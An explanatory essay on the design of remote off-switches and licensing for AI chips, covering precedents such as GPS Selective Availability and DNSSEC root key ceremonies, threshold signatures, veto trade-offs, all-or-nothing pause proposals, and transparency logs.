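ASML and TSMC may be able to remotely disable the ASML extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC depends on to make the most advanced chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said the companies had ways to do this if China invaded Taiwan (South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). ASML had reassured Dutch officials who asked about the threat, and the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*.

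No invasion has happened, so the absence of any known shutdown is very weak evidence of restraint and doesn't show whether the mechanism would work. An invading army could block a remote command by cutting the network connection first.

ASML's machines could also be denied to an invader more slowly, without a shutdown command. Evertiq's *ASML* observes that the machines, which cost more than €200 million each, need many specialist technicians, who would be unlikely to stay through an invasion. Without them the machines would stop working. The technicians are like an expiring licence, because whoever captures the factory would need continuing help from people who can refuse it.

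Publicity may be part of the purpose. If Beijing believes the factories would be useless after an invasion, it has one less reason to invade. The same reasoning would favour announcing an off-switch meant to protect AI clusters from capture, although customers would then also know that someone could use the switch against them.

### The United States gives up degrading GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the clearest case of a government abandoning such a power. The US Department of Defense runs the satellites, and from 1990 it made the public signal less accurate under a policy called Selective Availability. Leick explains in *Letter from the Editor* that the satellites broadcast slightly false data about their orbits and varied the timing of their clocks. American forces had receivers that could correct for this, but everyone else could find a position only to within about 100 metres.

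The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal to keep enemies from guiding weapons with it, but this affected every civilian user in the world. It also hindered American troops during the Gulf War, who had too few military receivers and used civilian ones, so the Pentagon temporarily turned the degradation off.

President Bill Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, he promised civilians positions up to ten times more accurate. By then the policy was worth much less, because ground stations at known locations could measure the error and broadcast corrections. Even the US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships. But Lopez reported at the time that the Pentagon had White House approval to degrade the signal again in particular regions.

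The government took longer to remove the capability. In September 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. The Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites* says this made the 2000 decision permanent, and the official GPS website's page on *Selective Availability* adds that civilian users had worried about the feature until then. The first GPS III satellite launched in December 2018, so for more than 18 years users relied on satellites built with the feature and on the government's promise not to use it.

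A government that changed its mind about off-switches in AI chips would face a similar delay. It could immediately promise to keep signing licences, but a switch fixed in the silicon would remain in every chip already sold, and a later government could break the promise while those chips were still in use.

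## Requiring several parties to authorize a command

A promise like the one the US government made about GPS holds only if whoever next controls the system keeps it. Threshold authorization divides control of an off-switch among several parties, so that a command is valid only if at least k of n named parties sign it. A thief, a coup plotter or a president would then need signatures from k parties instead of one. But chips with expiring licences stop working if the licences aren't renewed, so requiring more signatures for each licence lets a smaller group shut the chips down by refusing to sign.

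### Splitting a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's solution uses geometry.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by a random amount, say 4, with each step to the right. Its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19, and each person receives one of these points. Any two people can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One person has only a single point, and a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. If three people are required, a parabola replaces the line, because it takes three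 points to determine a parabola. Real schemes work with remainders, as RSA does, so that when k shares are required, k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret.

To sign, the parties still have to combine their shares. In Shamir's version, a machine rebuilds the key, signs and then destroys its copy. Someone who tampered with the machine could keep the key and sign without the parties from then on.

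With a threshold signature, the parties sign without rebuilding the key. In the toy RSA example, the signing key was 27 and the file's fingerprint was 7. Suppose one party holds the number 10 and another holds 17, which add up to 27. The first party raises 7 to the 10th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 34. The second does the same with the 17th power and gets 17. Multiplying 34 by 17 gives 578, and dividing that by 55 leaves a remainder of 28, the same signature the whole key would have produced. This example needs both parties, but cryptographers can combine the method with Shamir's shares so that any k of n parties are enough. Whoever splits a key has seen all of it, so parties who distrust one another would generate their shares jointly.

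The result is an ordinary signature, so it would work with Petrie's security blocks, which contain a fixed public key. Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler method for flexHEG, in which each party has its own key and the guarantee processor counts signatures. In their sample code, the processor ignores signatures from anyone not on its list, counts each party once and accepts an update as soon as it has k valid signatures. Separate signatures also show who approved an update. Proving that a party did not sign it is harder, and Petrie and Aarne think this would probably take evidence from every device that holds that party's key.

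Both methods have to cover firmware as well as licences, or the manufacturer could still remove the check by itself.

### How many can permit and how many can refuse

If k of n parties must sign a licence, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Under a three-of-five rule, any three parties can permit and any three can deny. Under a five-of-five rule, all five must agree to permit, but any one can deny. The numbers needed to permit and to deny always add up to n + 1, so making the power to permit harder to abuse makes the power to deny easier to abuse, and vice versa.

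Suppose there are five signers and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. A corrupt signer does whatever some wrongdoer wants. Wrongful permission means that corrupt signers can license chips that ought to be off, and wrongful denial means that they can stop chips that ought to run. Under a three-of-five rule, either one takes at least three corrupt signers, and the chance of that is:

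10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or 0.86%

| Signatures required | Refusals that deny | Chance of wrongful permission | Chance of wrongful denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

With a single signer, both chances would be 10%. A three-of-five rule would cut each to below 1%. Requiring all five signatures would make wrongful denial four times as likely as with a single signer.

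An explicit "off" command reverses the last two columns. If chips run until they receive a command signed by all five parties, a wrongful shutdown requires five corrupt signers, while a single corrupt signer can block a needed shutdown. But the chips' owner can keep such a command from reaching them.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to get the same protection without that weakness, which is to let chips run with a licence from any one of several major states. All of those states would then have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. This is the one-of-five rule in the table, so its drawback is that one captured or careless state can keep a dangerous project running. People should therefore want a low k if they mainly fear that someone will use the off-switch to dominate others, and a high k if they mainly fear reckless AI projects.

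A system can also use different thresholds for different commands. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing a chip's whole ruleset and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within fixed limits. Sastry and colleagues would require unanimity for the riskiest training runs. Chips would begin such a run only after every party had signed the specific workload, and the signers might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the same idea among the features that allied chip-producing states could require. A refusal would block a new run but leave existing services working, so it would deny much less than withholding all licences.

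Sastry and colleagues warn that requiring several parties to authorize a command could hand "enormous power" to every party with a veto. The signers would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the developer might have good reasons to keep the details secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into cryptographic proofs that show a run meets certain conditions without revealing anything else about it.

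### Approvers, majorities and vetoes

When every approver must sign each change, as in the flexHEG treaty Aarne and Petrie describe, the approver most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers tends to make the rules laxer and slower to change. Smaller states have less reason to join the treaty if they have no say in approving changes, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could share one approver's seat.

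The alternative is a vote. Some states might have more votes than others, and a large company might negotiate a vote of its own. Shamir's method handles unequal votes easily. For example, if a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and signing requires three shares, the president can sign alone or three executives can sign together.

In a vote, though, a coalition can choose to harm one member. For example, Aarne and Petrie suggest it could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to make that state share its technology. Major states would therefore insist on having enough votes to block any change. Aarne and Petrie put that number at n − k, but it should be n − k + 1. With ten votes (n) and a threshold of seven (k), a change can still pass with three refusals, so blocking it takes four. They also see an argument for letting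 a supermajority overrule a single state, because this could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful.

Aarne and Petrie propose a lower threshold for extending expiring rules than for approving new ones, so an approver who can block a change cannot necessarily stop the chips. Suppose all five approvers must sign new rules but any three can extend the old ones. One approver can then block a change, but the chips stop only if at least three refuse to extend the old rules.

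The approvers could also accept that each of them can halt everything. Aarne and Petrie think some people would see this as fair, because AI development could endanger everyone and so might need everyone's consent. The veto would be more acceptable if it covered only chips used for AI research, while chips running finished products fell back on a baseline ruleset. A state behind in AI would still be tempted to freeze research until the leading states made concessions.

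Another approach is to let owners decline updates. However many signers agreed, and even if they were corrupt, they could use an update to loosen the rules but not to force tighter ones on anyone, an arrangement that Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet. But the signers also could not force owners to fix a security flaw, and the rules would have to be strict from the start, before anyone knew how strict they needed to be.

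### Two sets of rules at once

An approver double signs when it signs stricter rules and then secretly extends the old ones for its own chips. Those chips cannot detect that newer rules exist.

The number of parties that must cheat by signing conflicting commands depends on the thresholds. If two conflicting commands each need k of n signatures, at least 2k − n parties must sign both. That is three parties under a four-of-five rule and one under a three-of-five rule. Under a two-of-five rule it is none, because two separate pairs could sign conflicting commands without either pair knowing of the conflict. If new rules need every approver's signature, everyone who signs a secret extension has signed both commands, so when an extension requires three signatures, three parties must cheat. A higher threshold for extensions therefore makes cheating harder, but it also lets fewer parties cause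 a lockout.

Aarne and Petrie propose two other defences. Chips could attest to which rules they have loaded and block any return to older ones, but a state might claim that the chips it was hiding had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and blocks any signature that conflicts with an earlier one. They leave the details of that device to further research. Publishing every signature would also help, if chips accepted only published ones.

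### When signers fail together

The figures in the table hold only if the signers are independent. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of an event that corrupts all five at once. The chance of wrongful denial under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.86% to 5.8%, and almost all of that comes from the shared event. Adding more signers of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk.

The most obvious way for one party to control several signers is through a shared government. If the signers are Nvidia, the US Commerce Department, an American university and two foreign regulators, the US government might be able to command or pressure three of the five, enough to authorize a command or block one. With five signers in five countries, a plotter would have to win over three governments, though a powerful state might still pressure its allies.

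Signers can also depend on the same supplier. If all five keep their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw in that model could expose them all. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although its wallet required several signatures. They had tampered with the web software through which the signers reviewed transactions, so the signers saw a routine transfer and approved a different one. The thieves needed neither a corrupt signer nor a stolen key. Similarly, a convincing false report that an AI project is dangerous could lead honest signers to cut it off.

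Coercion may be harder to prevent. Keeping signers' names secret would help protect them and their families from threats, but outsiders then couldn't check that the signers are independent.

A designer could choose signers whose interests conflict, such as a regulator, a court, a rival company and a foreign government. These signers would be less likely to conspire but more likely to disagree. In a licensing system, three honest signers who refuse for unrelated reasons have the same effect as three corrupt ones, because the chips stop in either case.

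### Stolen and lost keys

A thief who copies a whole licence-signing key can license any chip that accepts it, as Petrie points out, but cannot stop a chip, because the rightful holder can still sign licences. If someone destroys every copy of the key, nobody can sign licences and the chips stop permanently.

Splitting the key makes both theft and sabotage harder. Under a three-of-five scheme, a thief has to steal three shares and a saboteur has to destroy three. Shamir recommended creating 2k − 1 shares when k are needed to reconstruct the key, since the scheme then survives the loss of k − 1 shares and the theft of k − 1 others. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, one theft or loss would affect a tenth of the chips.

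The parties can also replace their shares without changing the key, by drawing a new curve that crosses the axis at the same point. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, so a thief has to collect enough shares between two replacements to rebuild the key. Replacing the shares doesn't help once someone has the whole key, because the chips still accept it.

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its online election because one trustee had accidentally lost their part of the key. The association had divided the key among three trustees and required all three to take part in decryption, so that no two could conspire to read the votes. IACR (2025) announced that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result and started the election again. It moved to a two-of-three rule for the new vote, according to Schneier,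 in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association could repeat its election within a month, but the owners of chips whose key was lost would have to buy new chips.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Sastry and colleagues compare multiparty control of compute to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting them to weapons it kept in Europe, so that neither allied troops nor anyone who captured a warhead could arm it without a code from higher command.

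The locks on nuclear weapons are a useful precedent for protecting chips against seizure, because they let a distant authority stop the people who physically have a device from using it. Governments have relied on these locks for decades, but nobody is publicly known to have stolen a nuclear weapon, so no thief is known to have tested them.

The locks on nuclear weapons are a poor precedent for sharing a decision. Sastry and colleagues describe them as requiring several authorized people, but in the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike. Lower-ranking officers carry out the order in pairs, which guards against one rogue officer but gives neither of them a say in whether to strike. A weapon is also almost always locked, so requiring fresh authorization for every use interrupts nothing. An AI chip runs all day, and its work would stop whenever the next licence failed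 to arrive.

People may also defeat a lock because it slows them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until the 1970s to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect the answers from forgery, and the chain of signatures depends on one root key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to take part before staff can activate the hardware that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, or to the two bodies that run its root.

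Each officer keeps a physical key to a safety deposit box, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. The box holds credentials for the signing hardware. The officers bring their keys to regular ceremonies, watch the signing and vouch for it publicly. *DNSSEC Information* lists a ceremony on 12 August 2026 to sign keys for the last three months of the year. These signatures expire, much like chip licences, so if five of the seven officers refused for long enough, computers that check the signatures would start rejecting valid answers.

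The ceremonies have taken place since 2010, so people from different organizations can keep up a routine of joint signing for years. But the officers have little to gain by refusing, and they approve much the same thing each time. The system also has a single operator, and the officers hold no shares of the root key, which stays in hardware at ICANN's own sites. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 proposal on the US Commerce Department's website, was closer to what a chip treaty would need because it would have given each of several organizations a share of the key.

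ICANN also relaxed the arrangement during the pandemic, which it notes forced the officers to attend ceremonies remotely. Some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, whom they were supposed to check, and the staff signed several quarters' worth of keys in one session. This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, and everyone could watch online. But a less honest operator of chip licences could use a real or invented emergency to collect the other parties' keys in the same way.

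Even routine replacement of the root key is slow. The operators aim to do it about every five years, but APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) dates the first change to October 2018, eight years after the system started. They published the next key in July 2024 and added it to the root in January 2025. Computers that update their trusted keys automatically wait 30 days before accepting a new one. According to ICANN, more than 95% of those that report their status had accepted it before the change on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) says the change went as planned, although some systems were reportedly affected, and that the operators plan to revoke the old key in January 2027.

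The key change took 27 months from publication to first use. The operators could move faster after a theft, but that would cut off more computers that had not yet received the new key. A chip authority whose key was stolen would face the same choice, and a chip that missed the update would stop working when its last licence ran out.

### Speed in an emergency

Gathering several signatures takes longer than gathering one, but the delay depends more on the share of signers a rule requires than on how many there are. Suppose each signer has an 80% chance of answering within an hour. A three-of-five rule succeeds within the hour 94% of the time, a five-of-nine rule 98%, and a five-of-five rule only 33%. These figures assume that signers agree as soon as they answer, but in a real crisis they might spend most of the hour arguing.

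Chips on expiring licences can be stopped without any signatures, though this may take days, but restarting them after a mistake requires k signatures. The approvers could shorten the time between renewals before a tense period, as Petrie and colleagues envisage for flexHEG updates. Petrie and Aarne note that frequent renewals are a burden, particularly at sites that keep their machines off the internet, and suggest one-way data links that let licences in and nothing out. Such links would not work with Petrie's security blocks, which must send out a fresh nonce before each licence.

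Someone at the site can act much faster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a facility's operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. An authority therefore doesn't need fast signatures to stop a dangerous project if the operator cooperates. For the same reason, a five-party rule doesn't protect the owner if officials arrive at the building and turn off the electricity. The rule would protect the owner more against officials who wanted to use the chips, since they would need k signatures to keep the chips running after the current licences expired.

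For chips that an authority can reach only by remote command, a designer could let a few signers order a brief suspension and require more signers for a longer one. For example, any two of five parties might suspend a cluster for 72 hours, and the suspension would lapse unless four confirmed it. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that corrupt signers could order a wrongful suspension would be 8.1%, compared with 0.86% under a three-of-five rule, but the suspension would last only three days. The chips would also have to reject a second suspension from the same two parties, who could otherwise renew it forever. Most companies could tolerate a three-day suspension, but it might give the organizers of a coup all the time they needed.

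## Switches that cannot single out a user, and computing that cannot be switched off

Enough signers acting together can use a command against a single company or country, however many signatures it needs. Designers can also restrict which commands the chips will obey, which prevents some abuses even by someone who holds every licence-signing key. Petrie and Aarne note that such a restriction has to sit in a part of the system that no update can change. Otherwise, whoever signs the firmware could remove it. Every restriction also rules out something an honest authority might want to do in an emergency.

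### One licence for every chip

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (first published as "d/acc: one year later"), proposed an off-switch that would stop all large-scale AI chips or none of them. It was meant to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for one or two years if an AI close to superhuman ability began to do catastrophic harm. Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that needed three signatures every week to keep the chip running, all from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work on every chip, so there would be "no practical way to authorize one device to keep running" without authorizing the others, as Buterin is quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*.

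Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and ordinary safety laws tend to exempt them. A check built into the hardware would make such exemptions harder. He left consumer devices out and expected the weekly chore to discourage anyone from adding them later. He returned to the idea in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin pushes back on Bernie Sanders*.

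Each licence in Petrie's security-block design, by contrast, matches a random number from one block on one chip, so the authorizer makes a separate decision every time. It can sign the numbers that Google sends and ignore Amazon's. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, too, the regulator would issue licences to individual operators. Petrie's 2024 firmware design names the chip in each licence. It treats a licence that works on thousands of chips, the kind Buterin's switch depends on, as an attack.

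### A clock or a counter

A shared licence can't contain one chip's random number, so it needs another limit, such as an expiry date, to stop owners from using it forever. For example, the signers publish a message that lets chips run until midnight on Sunday, and each chip checks that date against its own clock. The clock has to keep time while the power is off, and the owner must not be able to slow it or set it back.

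The other option is a counter. The signers number their weekly licences, each good for a week's worth of computing, and a chip refuses old numbers, as in Petrie's firmware design. Petrie describes a similar counter for security blocks that have no random-number generator, and estimates that daily licences over five years would use 2,000 bits of write-once memory. Weekly licences would use about 260 bits.

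A counter measures use rather than time, so owners can build up a reserve. A chip that runs half the time for 50 weeks uses 25 licences. Its owner still has the other 25, enough to run it continuously for almost six months after the signers stop. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk for cycle counters and suggest usage reports, but signers who cannot deny licences to one owner alone would have to rely on a fine or a court to act on a bad report. New chips would also have to leave the factory with their counters at the current number, or buyers could use all the old licences.

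Sharing a licence removes one objection to Petrie's blocks, because the chips no longer have to send anything out. An offline site could receive the weekly licence by radio or over a one-way link, and the signers would not need a list of owners.

The signers could still cheat by signing a licence and giving it only to a favoured company. If the licence leaked, everyone's chips could use it, but the company might keep it secret. Buterin suggests that chips could require a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof would show that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers keep.

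Petrie recommends giving different batches of chips different keys as a protection against theft. If each batch went to one customer, however, the keys could again be used to single out a customer. Mixing every batch among many customers would avoid this. Aarne and Petrie already propose distributing chips at random, though their reason is to keep an attacker from buying up a batch with a hidden flaw.

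### Whether blind signatures could help

A blind signature lets someone sign a number without seeing it. Neither Buterin nor Petrie proposes using one for chip licences; that application is an inference from how the method works.

In the toy RSA example, the public key was 3 and 55, the signing key was 27, and the signature on 7 was 28. Suppose 7 is a chip's random number. The owner picks a secret number, 4, raises it to the 3rd power and multiplies the result by 7, which gives 448. Dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 8, and the owner sends only the 8 to the signer. The signer raises 8 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and returns the remainder, 2. The owner then finds the number that leaves a remainder of 2 when multiplied by 4 and divided by 55. That number is 28, the normal signature on 7, so the signer has signed the 7 without seeing it.

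Blind signing hides the chip's number, but the signer can still see which account or network address the request came from. If owners hid those too, the signer could refuse anonymous requests. Petrie and colleagues point out the same weakness in anonymous location checks. The chip cannot detect whether the signer worked blind, so blind signatures would restrain the signer only as long as it agreed to use them. A shared licence is more robust because owners don't have to request it.

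### What an all-or-nothing switch cannot do

If a switch cannot single out one company, the signers can stop one reckless laboratory only by also stopping the chips that hospitals and banks rely on, and they might hesitate for too long. The switch also offers no protection against seizure. An army that captured a data centre, or a smuggler, could load the same public licence as everyone else, whereas an authority that issued chip-specific licences could let those for the captured or smuggled chips lapse.

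Buterin gave no circuit design. The signature check and the counter resemble parts that Petrie has specified, but a clock that the chip's owner can't tamper with and a proof of publication would take more work. A critic called the plan naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the plan was daunting and replied that almost all proposals for dealing with powerful AI are difficult. He considers the switch a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

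### A controller with exempt chips, or little need for any

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the controller of the switch owns 20. If 95% of everyone's chips have the switch, shutting them all down leaves the controller with 1 unit and its rivals with 4, so its share is still 20%. With a selective switch, the controller would keep all 20 of its units and hold 83% of the compute still running.

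The protection weakens quickly if the controller has set aside chips that lack the switch. The table shows the controller's share of the compute still running after an all-or-nothing shutdown.

| Controller's exempt chips | Share if rivals keep 4 units | Share if rivals keep 0.8 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20% | 56% |
| 4 units | 50% | 83% |
| 8 units | 67% | 91% |

With 8 exempt units, the controller loses more than half of its own computing and still ends up dominant. It might have obtained them by hoarding older chips, tampering with new ones or ordering a special batch for its armed forces. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test about one in every thousand finished devices. That gives a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip if there are 1,000 of them, and more than 99.9% if there are 10,000. But sampling works only at factories the inspectors know about, and it would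 miss a stockpile from before the scheme began.

Whoever controls the switch may also need very little computing of their own. Officials planning a coup with loyal soldiers could shut down everyone's AI for a week to blind their opponents, and lose little themselves. A state with 2% of the world's AI compute could do the same to hold back the leaders in AI, if it controlled one of the three signers.

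A 99% cut at the end of 2025 would still have left about 200,000 H100 equivalents running, two and a half times as many as the largest single site had in August 2024. Whoever had gathered those chips before the cut would have had a large advantage.

Consumer devices are a smaller loophole for training. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed agreement that would eventually let either the United States or China halt data-centre chips at any time. It says the largest successful training run across separate locations reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Running a finished model is much easier. Gomes notes that free tools already run compressed open-weight models on consumer hardware. Both plotters and the people trying to stop them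 could prepare such models before a shutdown.

### Computing that stays on

An all-or-nothing switch still lets its controllers stop everyone, but a baseline ruleset limits how much they can stop. In the flexHEG plan, a chip whose licence or rules had expired would still allow a short list of uses, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights.

Aarne and Petrie would permit small clusters after the guarantee processors had checked how many chips were linked and how fast data could leave the group, because a group with a fast outside connection might be part of a much larger cluster. They would set the permitted size near what criminals could put together anyway from consumer chips. Authorities could also sign particular workloads as safe, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation, and chips would accept those signatures forever.

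Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the baseline allows clusters of 250. After a shutdown, the company could regroup its chips into 400 separate clusters. If its model fits on 250 chips, it could keep serving customers but could no longer train a new model across the whole fleet. A government could not silence the AI services its opponents used by remote command, although it could still cut off their electricity. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips running finished products might never need a licence, and the off-switch would then apply to research and development.

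In exchange, nobody could recall an approved model that later turned out to be dangerous, or force owners to fix a bug in the baseline. A state that could approve its own workloads might use that power to escape international rules. People who captured a data centre could also run whatever the baseline allowed, so the baseline weakens the switch as a defence against seizure.

Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be too difficult for early flexHEG devices. Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler version that would guarantee each chip a minimum speed that nobody could revoke. The level is hard to choose. If every chip were guaranteed 10% of its speed, a controller with a fifth of the world's compute could still raise its share to 71% by slowing all its rivals to that minimum. A 50% minimum would limit its share to 33%, but would also rule out Buterin's emergency cut of 90%.

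### Rules that only loosen, and authority that runs out

A ratchet, in which owners can decline any update that tightens the rules, would keep a government from selling chips with mild rules and adding an operating licence later. It would also keep the government from responding to an unforeseen danger.

Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which a ratchet might work. After an AI disaster, governments could make new chips that refuse every large workload except those already known to be safe, and approve more over time. The first chips would go to data centres that only run finished models. Research would move to them after a pause. But better algorithms could eventually make even the permitted small workloads dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering the limit.

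Owners could still be pressured to accept new rules. For example, chips with the latest firmware might share advanced models only with chips that could prove they had the same version. A ratchet also does not prevent favouritism, since the signers could issue a looser update that worked only on one company's chips, allowing that company to train larger models than anyone else. To prevent this, every loosening would have to apply to all chips, like Buterin's licence. The optional, signed updates that a ratchet needs are already common, but the guarantee processor that would enforce the rules is still a proposal.

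A restriction can also be set to expire, so that the chip becomes free if nobody acts, whereas a chip under an operating licence would stop. The binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues propose work much like this. An owner commits its chips to certain rules for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early, and the chips can prove to others that the commitment exists. Two rival states could take turns binding a tenth of their chips at a time, so that neither took a large risk at once. If they made six-month commitments and renewed them three months before the end, a state that planned to leave would give three months' warning.

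Commitments of this kind prevent emergency powers from lasting indefinitely, as long as the authority cannot renew them without the owner's consent. If the United States had built an expiry date into its satellites' ability to degrade civilian GPS signals, users would not have had to rely on its promise for 18 years. But nobody can bind an owner who refuses, and a patient owner can wait for the commitment to run out. The chip's clock also needs protection, because an owner may be tempted to speed it up to end a restriction early, just as one with an expiring licence may be tempted to slow it down.

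### Proof without a switch

Chips could also provide proof of how they had been used without giving anyone the power to stop them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying their use. People could keep using current AI applications.

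In the flexHEG version, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each result, recording how much computing went into it. The receipts have to list each chip's work separately so that no work is counted twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A running total would add the returned 3,000 to the first chip's 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

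Receipts can also show that something did not happen. If a cluster can do 100 units of work in a month, and its owner has receipts for 70 units of customer service, 20 of weather simulation and 10 of idle time, it had no capacity left for a secret training run. Others can check this without seeing the customers' data.

The owner always knows what the chips are proving and can refuse, as Aarne and Petrie emphasize. No foreign signer can lock the chips. A government could still create a switch by law, for instance by ordering power companies to disconnect any cluster that failed to produce a proof.

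Without a switch, other states can respond to a violation only with outside pressure or by abandoning the limits themselves. All of them would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a broken agreement could turn into a very fast race. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects. Without a separate licence for each chip, other states would also find it harder to check that chips reported lost were really idle.

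Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would deter most cheating. In their model of two rival states, a state with a 75% chance of winning the race would do about as well by breaking the agreement as by keeping it. If quick detection cut that chance to 50%, breaking the agreement would be worth only about two-thirds as much as keeping it. The argument fails if a state could gain lasting dominance within hours. They found that implausible in April 2025, but it becomes more plausible as AI research speeds up.

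Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for the enclosure, the processor, the records of computing and the basic checks total roughly 40 to 80 person-years, not including the work of integrating the parts. They think seals that reveal tampering could be ready in one to three years. If a flexHEG is used only to produce proofs, updates can stay optional, because each proof includes the version of the rules it refers to.

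Optional updates would also help keep a proof system from becoming an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues point out that a device able to check a claim can probably also enforce a rule about it. If the guarantee processor sits on the chip's only data route, a forced update could make it block work it previously only recorded. To rule this out, a designer would have to let the processor read the data without being able to interrupt it.

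## Public logs that reveal secret use

A transparency log is a public record that people can add to but cannot secretly alter. It can show how the holders of an off-switch have used it, just as receipts can show how owners have used their chips. If chips accept only commands that appear in such a log, whoever signs the commands can still abuse that power, but not without leaving evidence.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

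Engineers build these logs from hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of data. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

Suppose a log holds eight operating licences. Its operator hashes each licence, then joins the hashes of licences 1 and 2 and hashes the result. The operator does the same for 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, and keeps joining and hashing in pairs until a single hash is left at the top. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing any licence changes the top hash. The operator publishes a signed summary containing the top hash, the date and the number of entries.

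To prove that licence 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of licence 4, the joint hash of licences 1 and 2, and the joint hash of licences 5 to 8. Without seeing the other seven licences, anyone can hash licence 3, combine the result with these three hashes in turn, and compare the outcome with the top hash in the summary.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that an entry is in it. With about a million entries (2²⁰), the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If 20 million chips each needed a weekly licence, the log would gain about a billion entries a year. After one year, a proof would take 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

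A different proof shows that the operator has only added entries. *RFC 9162*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for logs of website certificates, gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. Someone who kept the old top hash needs only one more hash, the joint hash of entries 5 to 7. Hashing the two together should give the new top hash, but would not if the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries. For a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

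### What Certificate Transparency caught

Web security provides the largest test of such logs. Browsers rely on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website. Dozens of organizations, called certificate authorities, can sign them, and a browser will generally accept any authority's certificate for any site.

In summer 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google and spy on Gmail users in Iran. Google could not see that DigiNotar had signed a certificate in its name. The fraud came to light about seven weeks later because Google's browser had a special check for Google's sites. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's systems on 3 September, and the company went bankrupt that month.

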